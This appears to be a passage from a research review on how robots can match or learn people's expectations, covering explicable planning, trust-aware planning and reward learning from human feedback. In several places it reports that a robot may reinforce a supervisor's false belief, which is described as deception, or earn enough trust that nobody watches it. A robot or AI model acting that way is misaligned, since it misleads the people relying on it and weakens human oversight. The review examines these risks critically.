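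Two recent proposals call for designers to match a robot's appearance to what it can do. One, by van Lier and colleagues, starts from the claim that nobody can fully align an autonomous robot with human values, so some of its behaviour will always be unwelcome. They call this misalignment acceptable if the remaining risk is limited, if imposing it on the people exposed can be justified, and if the assessment can change as new risks appear. People must also be able to anticipate roughly what the robot can and cannot do, as they do with animals. Van Lier and colleagues therefore want a robot's form, meaning what its appearance and labels suggest, to match its physical means of acting. Designers can remove misleading features, such as eyes that cannot see, or change the robot's abilities to suit its form. If a mismatch remains, they can use demonstrations and descriptions to show people where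 it lies.

Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) make a similar recommendation in *Humanoid Factors*. They propose a counterpart to ergonomics (the design of tools and workplaces around human abilities) that covers the physical, cognitive, social and ethical design of humanoid robots. They argue that an adult-sized humanoid leads people to expect adult competence, while a small, childlike one seems less competent but more approachable. A robot that looks more capable than it is will disappoint people and may quickly lose their trust, and one that looks less capable than it is may go unused. Neither proposal includes a test of whether matching a robot's form to its ability improves people's predictions. Kopecka and Such's results suggest the effect may be limited, since even a robot that looked very little like a person led people to expect explanations in terms of a mind.

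People also bring expectations to robots from their dealings with one another. Leahy and Siu observe that someone who sees a sleeping baby will fetch an object quietly without being told to, and someone asked for milk will look for a refrigerator. A robot lacks this knowledge unless it has learned it or an engineer has supplied it. To find such unstated conventions, Leahy and Siu looked at research on how infants acquire them and on people who do not share them. Their list includes expectations that agents move smoothly, adjust when conditions change and look at what they are about to handle, and that someone moving faster than usual is in a hurry. They propose that engineers check each part of a robot's design against the list and warn users which expectations the robot will not meet, but they have not yet tested this procedure.

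These first impressions change as people gain experience with a robot. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, asked 326 people to bet either on a robot arm putting a plastic bottle in the trash or on a coin toss. Participants bet before and after watching a video of the robot, and the researchers combined each choice with the participant's confidence to give a score from −5 to 5.

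| What the robot did | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Failed to grip the bottle | −3.40 |
| Froze | −2.46 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 |
| Threw away a stapler | −0.67 |
| Threw away a reusable thermos | +0.19 |

Participants lost more confidence in a robot that fumbled the right task than in one that smoothly did the wrong task, but the evidence that the type of failure matters was weak after correction for multiple tests. In the thermos condition, 42 per cent thought the robot had succeeded. Participants' confidence recovered once they saw the robot succeed. If the difference between the two types of failure is real, people judge what a robot can do partly by how fluently it moves, which could lead them to rely on a robot that has misunderstood its task.

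Good performance also raises the standard people apply. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) based several predictions on the idea that people correct a robot according to how much they trust it, but found strong evidence for the opposite of those predictions. The researchers suggest that people expect a lot from a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

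### The critique of theory of mind in robotics

All of this work treats an expectation as something in a person's head that a robot has to estimate. In *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, Jung (2026) argues that robotics relies too heavily on this view. He identifies three assumptions behind it: that hidden mental states give behaviour its meaning, that people understand one another by inferring those states, and that a passive observer has all the information needed to do so.

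Jung draws instead on sociological studies of conversation and everyday interaction. In his view, a raised hand is only a potential greeting until the other person responds to it as one. A robot should therefore treat each of its actions as a probe, watch how people respond, and repair the interaction if they take the action in a way it did not intend. Jung credits theory of mind with major advances, but he thinks that it explains only some social situations and that robots will reach a plateau if designers keep using it as their main foundation.

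Some evidence suggests that people's behaviour can be predicted without inferring their mental states. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes ROTE, a method that represents behaviour as short programs, much like scripts. ROTE predicted people's next actions about as accurately as human observers did. But it predicts what a person will do, and to avoid surprising someone, a robot needs to know what that person thinks the robot will do.

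Defenders of modelling internal states can also question one of Jung's main examples. He cites research from 2016 on self-driving cars that merge and negotiate with human drivers as proof that a machine can interact socially by modelling the dynamics of the interaction rather than internal states. But Dragan, who took part in that research, says the car had a reward function for human drivers, learned from data, and predicted how a driver pursuing that reward would respond to its movements. The reward function is an estimate of what drivers want, which is an internal state.

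A robot can also use theory of mind during an interaction. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), 30 people taught a card-sorting rule to a virtual learner. One version of the learner estimated what the teacher thought it knew. When that estimate differed from what it actually knew, it told the teacher which possibilities it had not yet ruled out. Teachers chose more informative cards with this version than with two versions that lacked this ability, and rated its feedback as more useful. They were not significantly more confident in the learner or faster overall, and many could not tell the versions apart. In *AToM* (2025), ten people each met a robot at a doorway 20 times. One participant settled into always going first, while another went first for several rounds and later began to give way. The robot kept revising its model of each person, and moved more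 efficiently when that person behaved consistently. Both systems adjust to how people respond, much as Jung recommends, but they do so by updating an estimate of what is in the person's mind.

Other defenders accept that current models are too rigid and want to improve them. In *Theory of Mind through Partially Ordered Plans*, Paster Shainkopf and Mirsky (2026) object that most models represent a person's actions as a single fixed sequence, and propose models that allow the same steps in several orders.

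Jung's critique is strongest for face-to-face encounters, where a robot can try something, see the reaction and correct itself within a second or two. The search robot's colleague is elsewhere, watching its track on an old floor plan, and can't react until the robot has turned toward the detour. To warn the colleague before it turns, the robot must estimate what the colleague believes.

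## Explicability: choosing the plan a person would expect

A robot that can estimate what its colleague believes can take the route the colleague expects, so it may not need to give a warning. Planning researchers call a robot's behaviour explicable to the degree that it matches what a person who knows the robot's goal expects. *Explicability?* treats explicability as a spectrum, because the robot usually does not know the person's model of it and so cannot guarantee that its plan fits.

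### Weighing task cost against surprise

Zhang and colleagues express the robot's choice as a single minimisation over the plans it can carry out:

minimise cost(π) + α · dist(π, π′)

Here π is the robot's plan, whose cost is computed in the robot's own model, and π′ is the plan the person expects based on their model of the robot. The function dist measures how far apart the two plans are. The reconciliation weight α converts this distance into task cost, so at α = 0 the robot ignores the plan the person expects.

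In the search example, a route's distance is the extra cost it would have according to the colleague's floor plan. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, use a similar measure and count a plan as explicable when its cost in the person's model is close to that of the best plan there. Adding the weighted distance to the true cost gives these totals:

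| Route | True cost | Distance | Total | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Side passage | 11 | 2 | 11 + 2α | 12 | 12.5 | 13 |
| Detour | 9 | 4 | 9 + 4α | 11 | 12 | 13 |

The detour and the corridor tie when 9 + 4α = 12, or α = 0.75. The robot takes the detour below that weight and the corridor above it. It never takes the side passage, because that route beats the corridor only when α is below 0.5 and beats the detour only when α is above 1.

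The robot never chooses the side passage, whatever the weight, because the passage saves too little task cost for the distance it adds. Switching from the corridor to the detour lowers task cost by 3 and adds 4 units of distance. The side passage adds half that distance, so it would have to lower task cost by more than half as much, to below 10.5, but its task cost is 11. If its task cost were 10, the robot would choose it at any weight between 0.5 and 1. Any weighted sum of two quantities skips compromises of this kind, even when a team might want one. For instance, a colleague might tolerate a small departure from the expected track but call the robot back after a large one.

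The switch point also depends on how the distance is measured. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) describes a binary measure, in which a plan is either one the person would have expected or not. The side passage and the detour would then both have a distance of 1, and the switch from detour to corridor would come at α = 3. A weight that suits one task and distance measure may therefore be far too high or too low for another. Zhang and colleagues suggest favouring expected behaviour more strongly where people work close to robots, as in an assembly warehouse, because surprises are riskier there.

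### Learning which actions make sense to people

The robot cannot observe π′, so it cannot calculate the distance directly. In the 2017 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues avoid reconstructing the expected plan. Drawing on psychological research, they assume that people understand a plan by linking its actions to tasks, for example, by seeing a series of arm movements as "picking up the cup". An action makes no sense to a person who can't link it to any task.

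Their example is a rover on a small grid that has to put a box in a storage area and observe two locations. A person watches it move and labels each action "collect", "store" or "observe". The rover drives to the nearest box and loads it, and the person labels both actions "collect". The person then expects it to head for the storage area. It drives elsewhere, but the person can explain the move as a trip to an observation point and labels it "observe". When the rover then drives straight back, the person can't think of a reason and leaves the label blank.

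The plan's explicability score is the share of its actions that have a label:

score = (number of labelled actions) / (number of actions)

A plan of ten actions with two blanks scores 0.8. The planner needs such scores for plans that nobody has seen, so the researchers trained a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels a whole sequence together. For each action, the model receives a description of the action and the facts that hold after it. It weighs how well a label fits both the action and the neighbouring labels, so the same movement can count as collecting in one plan and as pointless in another.

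The robot can use the trained model to score several plans that are nearly as efficient as possible, then pick the one that scores best. It can also use the score during the search, which Zhang and colleagues consider more efficient. They modified FastForward, a planner that builds a plan step by step and estimates the remaining steps by solving a simplified version of the problem. For each possible next state, the modified planner joins the steps chosen so far to the estimated remaining steps and labels the result. It then combines the score with the estimated distance to the goal to decide where to search next.

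Zhang and colleagues first tested this on simulated rovers, using a programmed rule instead of human judges. The rule left an action's label blank if the action brought the rover no closer to its known goal. The modified planner's plans scored significantly higher than those of ordinary FastForward. Zhang and colleagues reported that the plans took about 10 per cent more steps, but their averages for six trials show increases of between 0.4 and 11.6 per cent, or 6.5 per cent overall. In those trials the planner used a related score for how easily an observer could predict the next task. Using this score also raised explicability.

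In the experiment with people, a real robot built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took the robot more effort to lift, but observers could not tell them from the light ones. In one problem, the plan requiring the least effort put two light blocks on top of a heavy one, while the explicable plan moved the heavy block. The training set had 23 plans for towers three blocks high, and the tests included towers of up to five.

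Thirteen people watched videos of two plans for each of eight problems, labelled the actions and rated how comprehensible each plan was from 1 to 10.

| Planner | Actions that made sense | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan | 77.8% | 6.92 |
| Explicable plan | 97.3% | 9.65 |

Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The researchers chose problems in which the robot's most efficient plan was likely to confuse people, so the differences would probably be smaller in a robot's ordinary work.

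A more basic problem is that the labels may not measure what people expect. *Explicability?*, a later paper by several of the same researchers, objects that someone who can assign a task to an action did not necessarily expect that action. For example, the person watching the rover gave its trip to the observation point a label despite having predicted something else. In the blocks experiment, "building tower" was the only label available, so the figure of 97.3 per cent means only that people saw nearly every action as part of building a tower, whether or not they had expected it.

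### Comparing the robot's plan with an expected one

Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, return to comparing two plans. They assume that a designer can write down the person's model of the robot, using workplace norms or people's answers to questions. A planner finds the optimal plans in that model, which serve as the expected plans, and compares the robot's plan with the nearest of them. The robot cannot simply copy an expected plan, because the person may expect something impossible or far too inefficient for it.

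They measure the difference between two plans in three ways:

- Action distance is the share of actions that the plans do not have in common, 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A and B are the sets of actions in each plan.
- Causal link distance applies the same formula to links between actions, where one action makes a fact true and the next action needs that fact.
- State sequence distance compares the situation after each step, and treats any extra steps in the longer plan as complete mismatches.

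One of their examples shows why a single measure is not enough. A self-driving car can indicate before or after it changes lanes. Both plans contain the same actions, so the action distance between them is zero, although only indicating first would make sense to other drivers. The state sequence distance captures the difference because the indicator is on during the lane change in only one of the plans.

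To relate these distances to people's judgements, Kulkarni and colleagues had people mark each action in a set of plans as explicable or not. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict a plan's share of explicable actions from its three distances. The model accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in this share for the car and 75 per cent for a delivery robot.

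Their planner uses these predictions as it searches, but it cannot stop at the first plan that reaches the goal, because a plan's score can fall as the plan grows. This happens, for example, when a car turns left, parks and only then switches on its left indicator. The planner looks at all plans without loops up to a fixed cost limit and keeps any that score better than the last one it kept. Searching under a cost limit can find the compromise that a weighted sum misses. If the search robot had to find the most expected route costing no more than 11, it would take the side passage. Other researchers have since developed limits on cost and risk into separate methods.

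In the car study, 20 licensed drivers judged plans in a simulation and answered eight questions about how a self-driving car should behave. All 20 said that it should signal before changing lanes. They split almost evenly on two questions, which the researchers left out of the model. Ten people then judged plans for 13 new problems and gave the explicable plan a higher score than the most efficient one every time. In six of the problems the explicable plan was equally efficient, so the car could match expectations without losing efficiency.

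The delivery robot carried parcels, electronic devices and drinks on a tray. Its most efficient plan put a cup and a device on the tray together, and the explicable plan carried them separately in case the drink spilled. Nine people scored plans for eight problems and gave the explicable plans higher scores. Whenever there was a drink to deliver, those plans were less efficient because they required extra trips.

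People who gave the robot a lower rating for carrying a drink beside a laptop may have been surprised, or they may have thought it was a bad idea. *Explicability?* warns that the experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Kulkarni and colleagues could have recorded preferences instead of expectations. The car questionnaire makes this more likely because it asked what the car "should" do, so the answers are normative expectations. A planner trained on them may produce more acceptable behaviour than one trained on predictions alone, but its success would not show that people want a robot to do what they predict.

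*Explicability?* also questions whether a model trained on many people's judgements suits any one of them, because people's expectations of a robot's task plans can differ widely. On the two questions that divided the drivers, for example, a car designed to follow either answer would have gone against the views of nearly half the group. Later work on Explicable Policy Search applies the same trade-off between task and expectation to policies, using a learned score for expected behaviour.

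### When the person acts too

In these experiments, people watched the robot but took no part in its task, and the block-building robot had a goal independent of theirs. But teammates respond to what they see, and their responses change the robot's situation. Zakershahrak and Zhang give the example of a commander who is puzzled by a robot's long route, starts to monitor it more closely and sends it more commands. A plan that leaves out those commands no longer predicts well what the team will do.

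Their answer is to put the person's actions and the robot's into one joint plan:

minimise cost(π_joint) + α · dist(π_joint, π′_joint)

The robot predicts π_joint from its own model and its model of the person. The person predicts π′_joint from what they know about themselves and what they believe about the robot. Either can be wrong about the other, so the robot checks whether the person acts as it predicted. If they don't, it makes a new plan from the current situation and keeps the earlier actions as context for the labels.

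In the test, a person with an outdated floor plan told a simulated robot which of four marked locations to visit next, and could change the command at any time. After each robot action, the system asked whether the action made sense. The researchers trained a conditional random field on 34 recorded runs and tried the planner on four new problems. They compared its plans with plans from ordinary FastForward and with runs in which people directed a robot that used FastForward.

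| Source of the joint plan | Share of actions that made sense |
|---|---|
| Interactive explicable planner | 0.820 |
| Ordinary FastForward | 0.672 |
| People directing the robot | 0.811 |

The improvement over FastForward came from two of the four problems, where the scores rose from 0.56 to 0.714 and from 0.629 to 0.757. The planners tied on the other two.

The scoring also favours plans in which the person does more, because Zakershahrak and Zhang counted every human action as explicable, a choice they acknowledge is debatable. Suppose six of a robot's ten actions make sense, for a score of 0.6. If the plan adds five commands from the person, the score rises to 11 out of 15, or 0.73, although the robot is no easier to understand. The person may well consider this plan worse because of the extra commands. Reporting the robot's actions separately would remove the problem.

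The interactive version answers the complaint that the person is only an observer, at least in how it states the problem, but there is less evidence for it than for the original method.

### Ratings and team performance

*Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) reports that in human-agent teams, sharing beliefs about teammates' goals made people rate the collaboration more highly but did not improve performance. The researchers ran pilot studies, wrote tutorials and paid participants according to their results, which makes it less likely that people misunderstood the task. The study tested communication rather than expected behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence that a robot could get high explicability ratings without improving the team's performance.

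Zahedi and Sreedharan (2021) ran a more direct test in *Trust-Aware Planning*. They recruited 79 people, nearly all of them students, to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, participants could watch the robot and stop it if it seemed to be going wrong, or earn extra points by labelling images instead. They lost points if the robot failed. Their maps differed from the robot's, so the robot's most efficient plan usually looked impossible to anyone watching.

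In Zahedi and Sreedharan's study, the robot always followed the expected plan for one group of participants. For another group, it followed that plan while the participant's trust was low and switched to the plan that required the least work once trust was high. The researchers added up the robot's work and the time participants spent watching. This total averaged 3,170 for the first group and 156 for the second. Trust did not grow significantly faster in the first group.

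The size of that gap depends on how the researchers set up the tasks. In one of the four tasks, the expected plan had a cost of 500 and the lowest-cost plan had a cost of 19. In the other three, the expected plans had costs of 8, 12 and 17, and the lowest-cost plans had costs of 6, 6 and 8. Ten rounds of those three tasks could not have produced an average close to 3,170, so the task with the 500-cost plan must account for most of it. The experiment shows that always acting as expected can lead to a very high total cost when the expected plan has a very high cost, which the weighted objective already implies.

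Its results on trust also support explicable behaviour. A third robot, which always took the most efficient plan, ended with an average trust of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.74 for the robot that switched. Surprising people from the start seems to have lowered their trust in the robot. However, the researchers excluded participants who had watched in three rounds or fewer, and these may have been the most trusting.

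A weight that stays fixed for the whole working relationship is therefore hard to defend. *Explicability?* notes that research on the topic had considered only single encounters, and suggests that people may need expected behaviour less as they get used to a robot's quirks. Zahedi and Sreedharan's robot relied instead on people no longer checking it once they trusted it. That saves effort if the robot's model of the task is right, as the researchers assume. They warn that a robot with an uncertain model should not try to win complete trust, because nobody would then be watching when it made a mistake.

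### Conforming to a false belief

When a robot acts on a person's false belief, it gives them another reason to hold it. Take the earlier case of a colleague who is 70 per cent sure of the old floor plan and gives the true costs the remaining 30 per cent. With β = 1 as before, the robot's two main choices have opposite effects on that confidence:

| What the colleague sees | Confidence in the old floor plan afterwards |
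|---|---|
| Robot takes the corridor | 98% |
| Robot takes the detour | 4% |

If the robot clears the rubble and uses the corridor, it spares the colleague a moment of confusion. But unless the colleague notices how long the robot takes, they will become almost certain of something false, and may send a medic toward another passage that has collapsed. The detour surprises them only once, because if the robot has to make the same trip again, they will give the detour a probability of 81 per cent, up from 26.

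The definition of explicability permits this because it compares the robot's behaviour only with what the person believes. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* explains that legible behaviour has to make the robot's real goal seem likely, but explicable behaviour need not make the person's beliefs any more accurate. *Explicability?* adds that a robot could achieve the goal a person expects while pursuing another one, and its plan would still count as explicable. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge deception by "conforming to or reinforcing wrong human expectations" as an extreme use of their approach.

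Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, found evidence that people hold on to false beliefs in this way. They told 60 people that a taxi was picking up guests for a convention early in the morning, which led them to expect light traffic, but traffic was heavy. Guests who were further away paid double, so the taxi should have collected them if traffic was light. Each participant saw one of three schedules, one step at a time, and after each step reported what they thought about the traffic.

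| Schedule | Payoff | What participants came to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable | 5.2 | Mixed views |
| Expected in light traffic | −2.4 | Traffic was light |
| Planned for changing beliefs | 4.2 | Traffic was heavy |

The schedule that people expected lost money and left their mistaken belief in place. The most profitable one confused them because it alternated between near and distant guests. The third began with a distant guest and then included only near ones. This gave participants a reason to revise their belief, and the remaining choices then made sense. Participants also reported a lower workload with this schedule than with the most profitable one (p = 0.016). The difference from the expected schedule was less certain (p = 0.064). There was only one schedule of each kind, so the results may partly depend on the particular guests chosen.

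To build the third schedule, Hanni and Zhang replaced the fixed expectation with one that changes as the person watches:

score = (1/T) Σₜ Σ_M P(aₜ | M) · bₜ(M)

Here aₜ is the robot's action at step t, T is the number of steps, and bₜ(M) is how strongly the person believes at that step that the robot is following model M. P(aₜ | M) is the probability that someone who held that model would expect the action. The planner maximises this score minus a weighted cost. An early surprise lowers the score, but it can be worthwhile if it changes the person's belief so that they expect later actions.

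Hanni and Zhang illustrate this with a heat-sensitive robot that retrieves valuables from a burning building. If the robot first skips the obvious corridor beside a fire, the supervisor infers that it avoids heat and expects it to go the long way round a later fire. Taking a short passage past the second fire would save a little effort but undermine the supervisor's explanation. The method requires the robot to have a list of the models a person might hold, including the true one, and assumes that people revise their beliefs fairly rationally.

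Other researchers would have the robot tell the person that the belief is wrong. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) treats expected behaviour and explanation as complementary ways to bring a person's expectations closer to the robot's model, and the model closer to those expectations. Kulkarni and colleagues reply that explanations take attention, which people may lack in an emergency, and that sometimes the robot cannot communicate at all. Conforming may then be the best choice, provided that nobody will rely on the false belief for anything important. If the search robot's radio works, explaining is probably better, because taking the corridor has a plan cost 3 higher than the detour, and a short message about the rubble would probably add less.

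## Learning what people expect from their judgements and reactions

The search robot can use the old floor plan to work out what its colleague believes. Most robots have no such record and have to infer what people expect from their ratings, choices and reactions. This evidence is hard to interpret because people's judgements of a robot depend on both what they want and what they believe its actions will do.

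### Wishes and beliefs in one answer

Suppose the search robot knows nothing about the floor plan and repeatedly asks the colleague which route to take. The colleague wants only to keep the cost down and, as worked out earlier for β = 1, chooses the corridor 86.7 per cent of the time, the side passage 11.7 per cent and the detour 1.6 per cent. If a learning program assumes the colleague knows the routes' true costs of 12, 11 and 9, the colleague will usually appear to choose the highest-cost route. The reward that best fits these choices is about +1.7 per unit of cost, but the colleague's actual reward is −1. A robot that used the fitted reward would seek out high-cost routes.

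Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, showed that existing learning methods can fail because they assume people understand the robot's dynamics, meaning the probabilities that link its actions to their results. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner stays out of the living room because it gets stuck on hardwood. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating even though it cleaned every room it could.

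In one simulation, a robot moved on a grid of 49 squares with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. The simulated person believed that the command "up" moved the robot down and vice versa. If the reward was at the top, this person would give "up" a low rating because they thought it led away from the reward. Two methods that assumed the person's beliefs were correct learned rewards that favoured moving in the wrong direction.

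Gong and Zhang's own method estimates the person's wishes and beliefs together. It assumes that people work out what they would expect the robot to do, then rate its behaviour by how well it matches:

rating = highest rating × (π(a₁|s₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · … · π(aₙ|sₙ))^(1/n)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the person expects action a in state s, and n is the number of actions. If the person expected a robot's two actions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the rating would be the square root of 0.9 × 0.4, which is 0.6, or 6 out of 10. The method searches for the rewards and beliefs that best account for all the ratings. In the simulation, its reward estimate was 12.2 units from the true rewards, compared with 26.7 for a version that treated the person's beliefs as correct.

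The researchers also tested the method on people's ratings of a robot that fetches coffee in the rain and may spill it if it uses an umbrella. Some participants saw a humanoid robot and others a wheeled one, with 12 valid responses for each. The researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill, but participants who saw it thought the umbrella raised the risk of a spill more than the other group did (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale). They also cared more about the robot getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). The full method correctly inferred this difference from the ratings, while the version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred the opposite. This is weaker evidence than the simulation result, because the error reversed a comparison between two small groups rather than a person's wishes.

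The same ratings can often come from several combinations of wishes and beliefs. Someone who approves of the umbrella may dislike wet robots, or may think that the coffee is safe. Gong and Zhang acknowledge this problem, and they choose between such explanations partly through their method's starting assumptions. They discuss a 2018 proof that nobody can separate wishes from other causes of behaviour without assumptions, and argue that it applies only when the person's way of reasoning is also unknown. They avoid that case by assuming that people reason approximately rationally, an assumption that may be false.

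Another option is to learn the beliefs first, from tasks in which the robot already knows the goal. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, inferred a person's beliefs about a machine's dynamics from how they controlled it. In simulations, they used these beliefs to learn accurate rewards from misguided demonstrations, which a standard method could not do. A search team could try this in training by asking the colleague to steer the robot to a marked spot and looking for consistent mistakes.

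In simulations, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) found that a person's false belief caused little error in the rewards a robot learned when the belief hardly changed the person's behaviour. For example, if the colleague were wrong about a staircase that no sensible route would use, the mistake would not affect their choice of route.

### Evidence that beliefs change feedback

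Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested the effect of beliefs in a randomised experiment with 211 people, mostly students. Participants helped plan routes for Elfie, a game character who had to cross a grid full of holes to reach a cookie. The researchers told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery and sloped toward the holes. The goal was the same for everyone. Participants never saw Elfie move, so they could not revise their beliefs by watching.

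Participants then gave feedback in three ways: choosing between two routes, dragging points on a planned route to correct it, and placing obstacles to interrupt a route and force a new plan. Those who thought a slip was more likely favoured routes further from the holes. The instructions changed this belief, which shifted feedback by 0.59 standard deviations when the pictures showed grass (95 per cent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.92) and by 0.33 when they showed ice (0.15 to 0.55). The researchers found no evidence that the relationship between belief and feedback differed across the three kinds of feedback, so a designer probably can't avoid the problem by asking for corrections instead of comparisons.

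The instructions also affected feedback in ways that the belief question did not capture, and with the ice pictures this effect was larger than the one it did capture. A single five-point question may have measured the belief poorly, or some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that a description of the ground changes people's feedback, but weaker evidence about how much of the change comes from belief.

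People's judgements also depend on how well they think a robot will act later. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Someone who believes the car will drive perfectly may prefer the cliff road. If the car learns from that preference but drives imperfectly, it may go over the edge. Dandekar and colleagues changed study participants' beliefs about an agent's abilities and found that their preferences changed significantly. They argue that people should give feedback with the agent's abilities after training in mind, which are often less than perfect.

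### Learning the expectation without separating its causes

A robot has to separate people's wishes from their beliefs to learn what they want, but not to learn what they expect, because an expectation already combines the two. *Explicable Policy Search* (Gong and Zhang, 2022) uses this to extend explicable planning to policies in uncertain environments. Its method compares probabilities instead of using the earlier action labels and plan distances.

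They compare two distributions over trajectories, where a trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The first, p_A(τ), is how likely each trajectory is under the robot's policy and its true dynamics. The second, p_H(τ), is how likely the person thinks it is. The robot chooses the policy that maximises

average return − λ · KL(p_A ‖ p_H), where KL(p_A ‖ p_H) = Σ p_A(τ) log(p_A(τ) / p_H(τ))

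The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 0 when the two match, and it grows when the robot often does things that the person thinks unlikely. Explicability is the negative of this divergence, so its highest value is 0. Gong and Zhang write the reconciliation weight as λ.

For the search robot, the colleague's expected probabilities for β = 1 give these figures:

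| Robot's policy | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Always the corridor | 0.14 |
| Always the side passage | 2.14 |
| Always the detour | 4.14 |
| Each route as often as the colleague expects | 0 |

Apart from the extra 0.14, the first three figures are the distances of 0, 2 and 4 used earlier. The two approaches differ in the last row, where a robot that always takes the corridor does not get a perfect score because the colleague was only 86.7 per cent sure it would. At λ = 1, the best policy takes the corridor about 58 per cent of the time and each of the other routes 21 per cent. Gong and Zhang considered scoring a policy by the average probability that the person gives its trajectories, which would favour always taking the corridor. They rejected this because they wanted each trajectory to occur as often as the person expects. That makes sense if the person expects varied behaviour, but the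 colleague is just unsure which route the robot will take and has no reason to want it to vary.

The next step shows why the robot can treat the person's beliefs and expected policy as one quantity. The probability of a trajectory is a product over its steps:

p_A(τ) = ρ(s₀) Π T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) π(aₜ | sₜ)

p_H(τ) = ρ(s₀) Π T_H(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) π_H(aₜ | sₜ)

Here ρ(s₀) is the probability of the starting state, T is the robot's true dynamics and π its policy. T_H is what the person believes about the dynamics, and π_H is the policy they expect. Dividing one product by the other cancels ρ(s₀), and taking the logarithm turns what is left into a sum:

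log(p_A(τ) / p_H(τ)) = Σ [log T + log π − log T_H − log π_H]

The robot has its own policy and can estimate the true dynamics from experience. The two hidden terms, log T_H and log π_H, appear only added together, so the robot needs only their sum. Gong and Zhang call this sum the surrogate reward function, u_H. Substituting it into the objective gives each step a reward of

r + λ(u_H + H_T + H_π)

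where r is the task reward, and H_T and H_π measure the randomness of the robot's surroundings and of its policy. They discount later steps in the usual way, which makes the result an approximation of the original objective. The term H_T gives the robot an incentive to go where results are more random, since its own choices matter less there and a mismatch with the expected policy is less visible. A designer may not want that incentive near people.

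To learn u_H, the robot shows people pairs of short clips of its behaviour and asks which is more expected. The method assumes that they choose the first clip, σ₁, with probability

P(σ₁ more expected than σ₂) = exp(Σ u_H(σ₁)) / [exp(Σ u_H(σ₁)) + exp(Σ u_H(σ₂))]

where each sum runs over the steps in a clip. If the colleague called the corridor more expected than the side passage 88 per cent of the time, the robot would infer a difference of 2 in their scores. That is the difference in cost on the floor plan, which the robot has never seen. To save people effort, the method asks mostly about pairs whose answer it is least able to predict.

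Gong and Zhang prove that exactly one surrogate reward function reproduces the person's expected distribution. They write it as a function of only the state and action, but T_H also depends on the next state, so the match is exact only if the reward function does too. Finding this function would also require comparisons of every pair of trajectories, which is impractical, so they normalise the scores they learn.

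Combining the two terms saves effort, but the robot can then learn only that the colleague does not expect the detour, not which belief is responsible. It therefore cannot use the surrogate reward to choose an explanation. As with the earlier car questionnaire, people may also say what the robot should do instead of what they predict it will do.

### Tests on simulated ground and a sleety road

Gong and Zhang first tested the method with simulated people on four maps. On two of them, the person expected the robot to slip on ice and cross sand easily, but the robot actually handled ice well. On the first of these maps, sand would trap the robot, so it crossed the ice despite the expectation. A robot using a rival method, which multiplied two separately learned policies, got stuck in the sand there. On the second, sand was passable but slower, and the robot took the expected route, with a slightly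 lower return than a robot that considered only the task (92.4 against 93.3). The new method had the highest explicability score on all four maps, but it beat the task-only robot by only one to three points. The researchers also set λ by hand.

The researchers then tested it with people, using a simulated self-driving car. The car is following another vehicle on a motorway when that vehicle suddenly slows down. On a sleety road, braking works poorly and changing lanes is safer. They showed participants how the car braked in normal conditions, told them the road was now sleety, and asked which of several clips best matched their expectations. Of the 14 participants with valid responses, 12 chose a clip in which the car still slowed down effectively.

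The same participants compared pairs of clips, and three methods learned to drive. The researchers then showed the results to 11 new people, told them the road was sleety, and asked for ratings from 1 to 10.

| Method | What the car did | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Explicable policy search | Braked, then changed lanes | 7.6 |
| Human feedback only | Braked and stayed in lane, getting dangerously close | 5.9 |
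| Task reward only | Changed lanes at once | 5.0 |

The averages differed significantly (p = 0.037), but that test compares all three methods at once and does not show which ones differ. The combined method led the task-only car by 2.6 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 4.7. It led human feedback alone by 1.7 points, with an interval of about −0.3 to 3.7, so these ratings do not establish that the combination is better than feedback alone. Both intervals were calculated for this report from the published averages and standard deviations. Like the researchers' own test, they treat the ratings as coming from different people, although each person rated all three methods. Comparing each person's own ratings could give a clearer answer.

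The finding about braking is stronger. Twelve of the 14 participants held the false belief, which is enough to conclude that most people like these participants do, although the true share could be anywhere from about 60 to 96 per cent. The ratings of the three cars come from one traffic situation and one recorded drive for each method. Participants rated how much they liked the driving, and they may have liked the combined behaviour because it looked safe, because they expected the car to brake, or both. The study therefore shows that the method can produce behaviour that some people like in a case where their beliefs are wrong, but not how often it would do so on real roads.

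### Expectations that change as people watch

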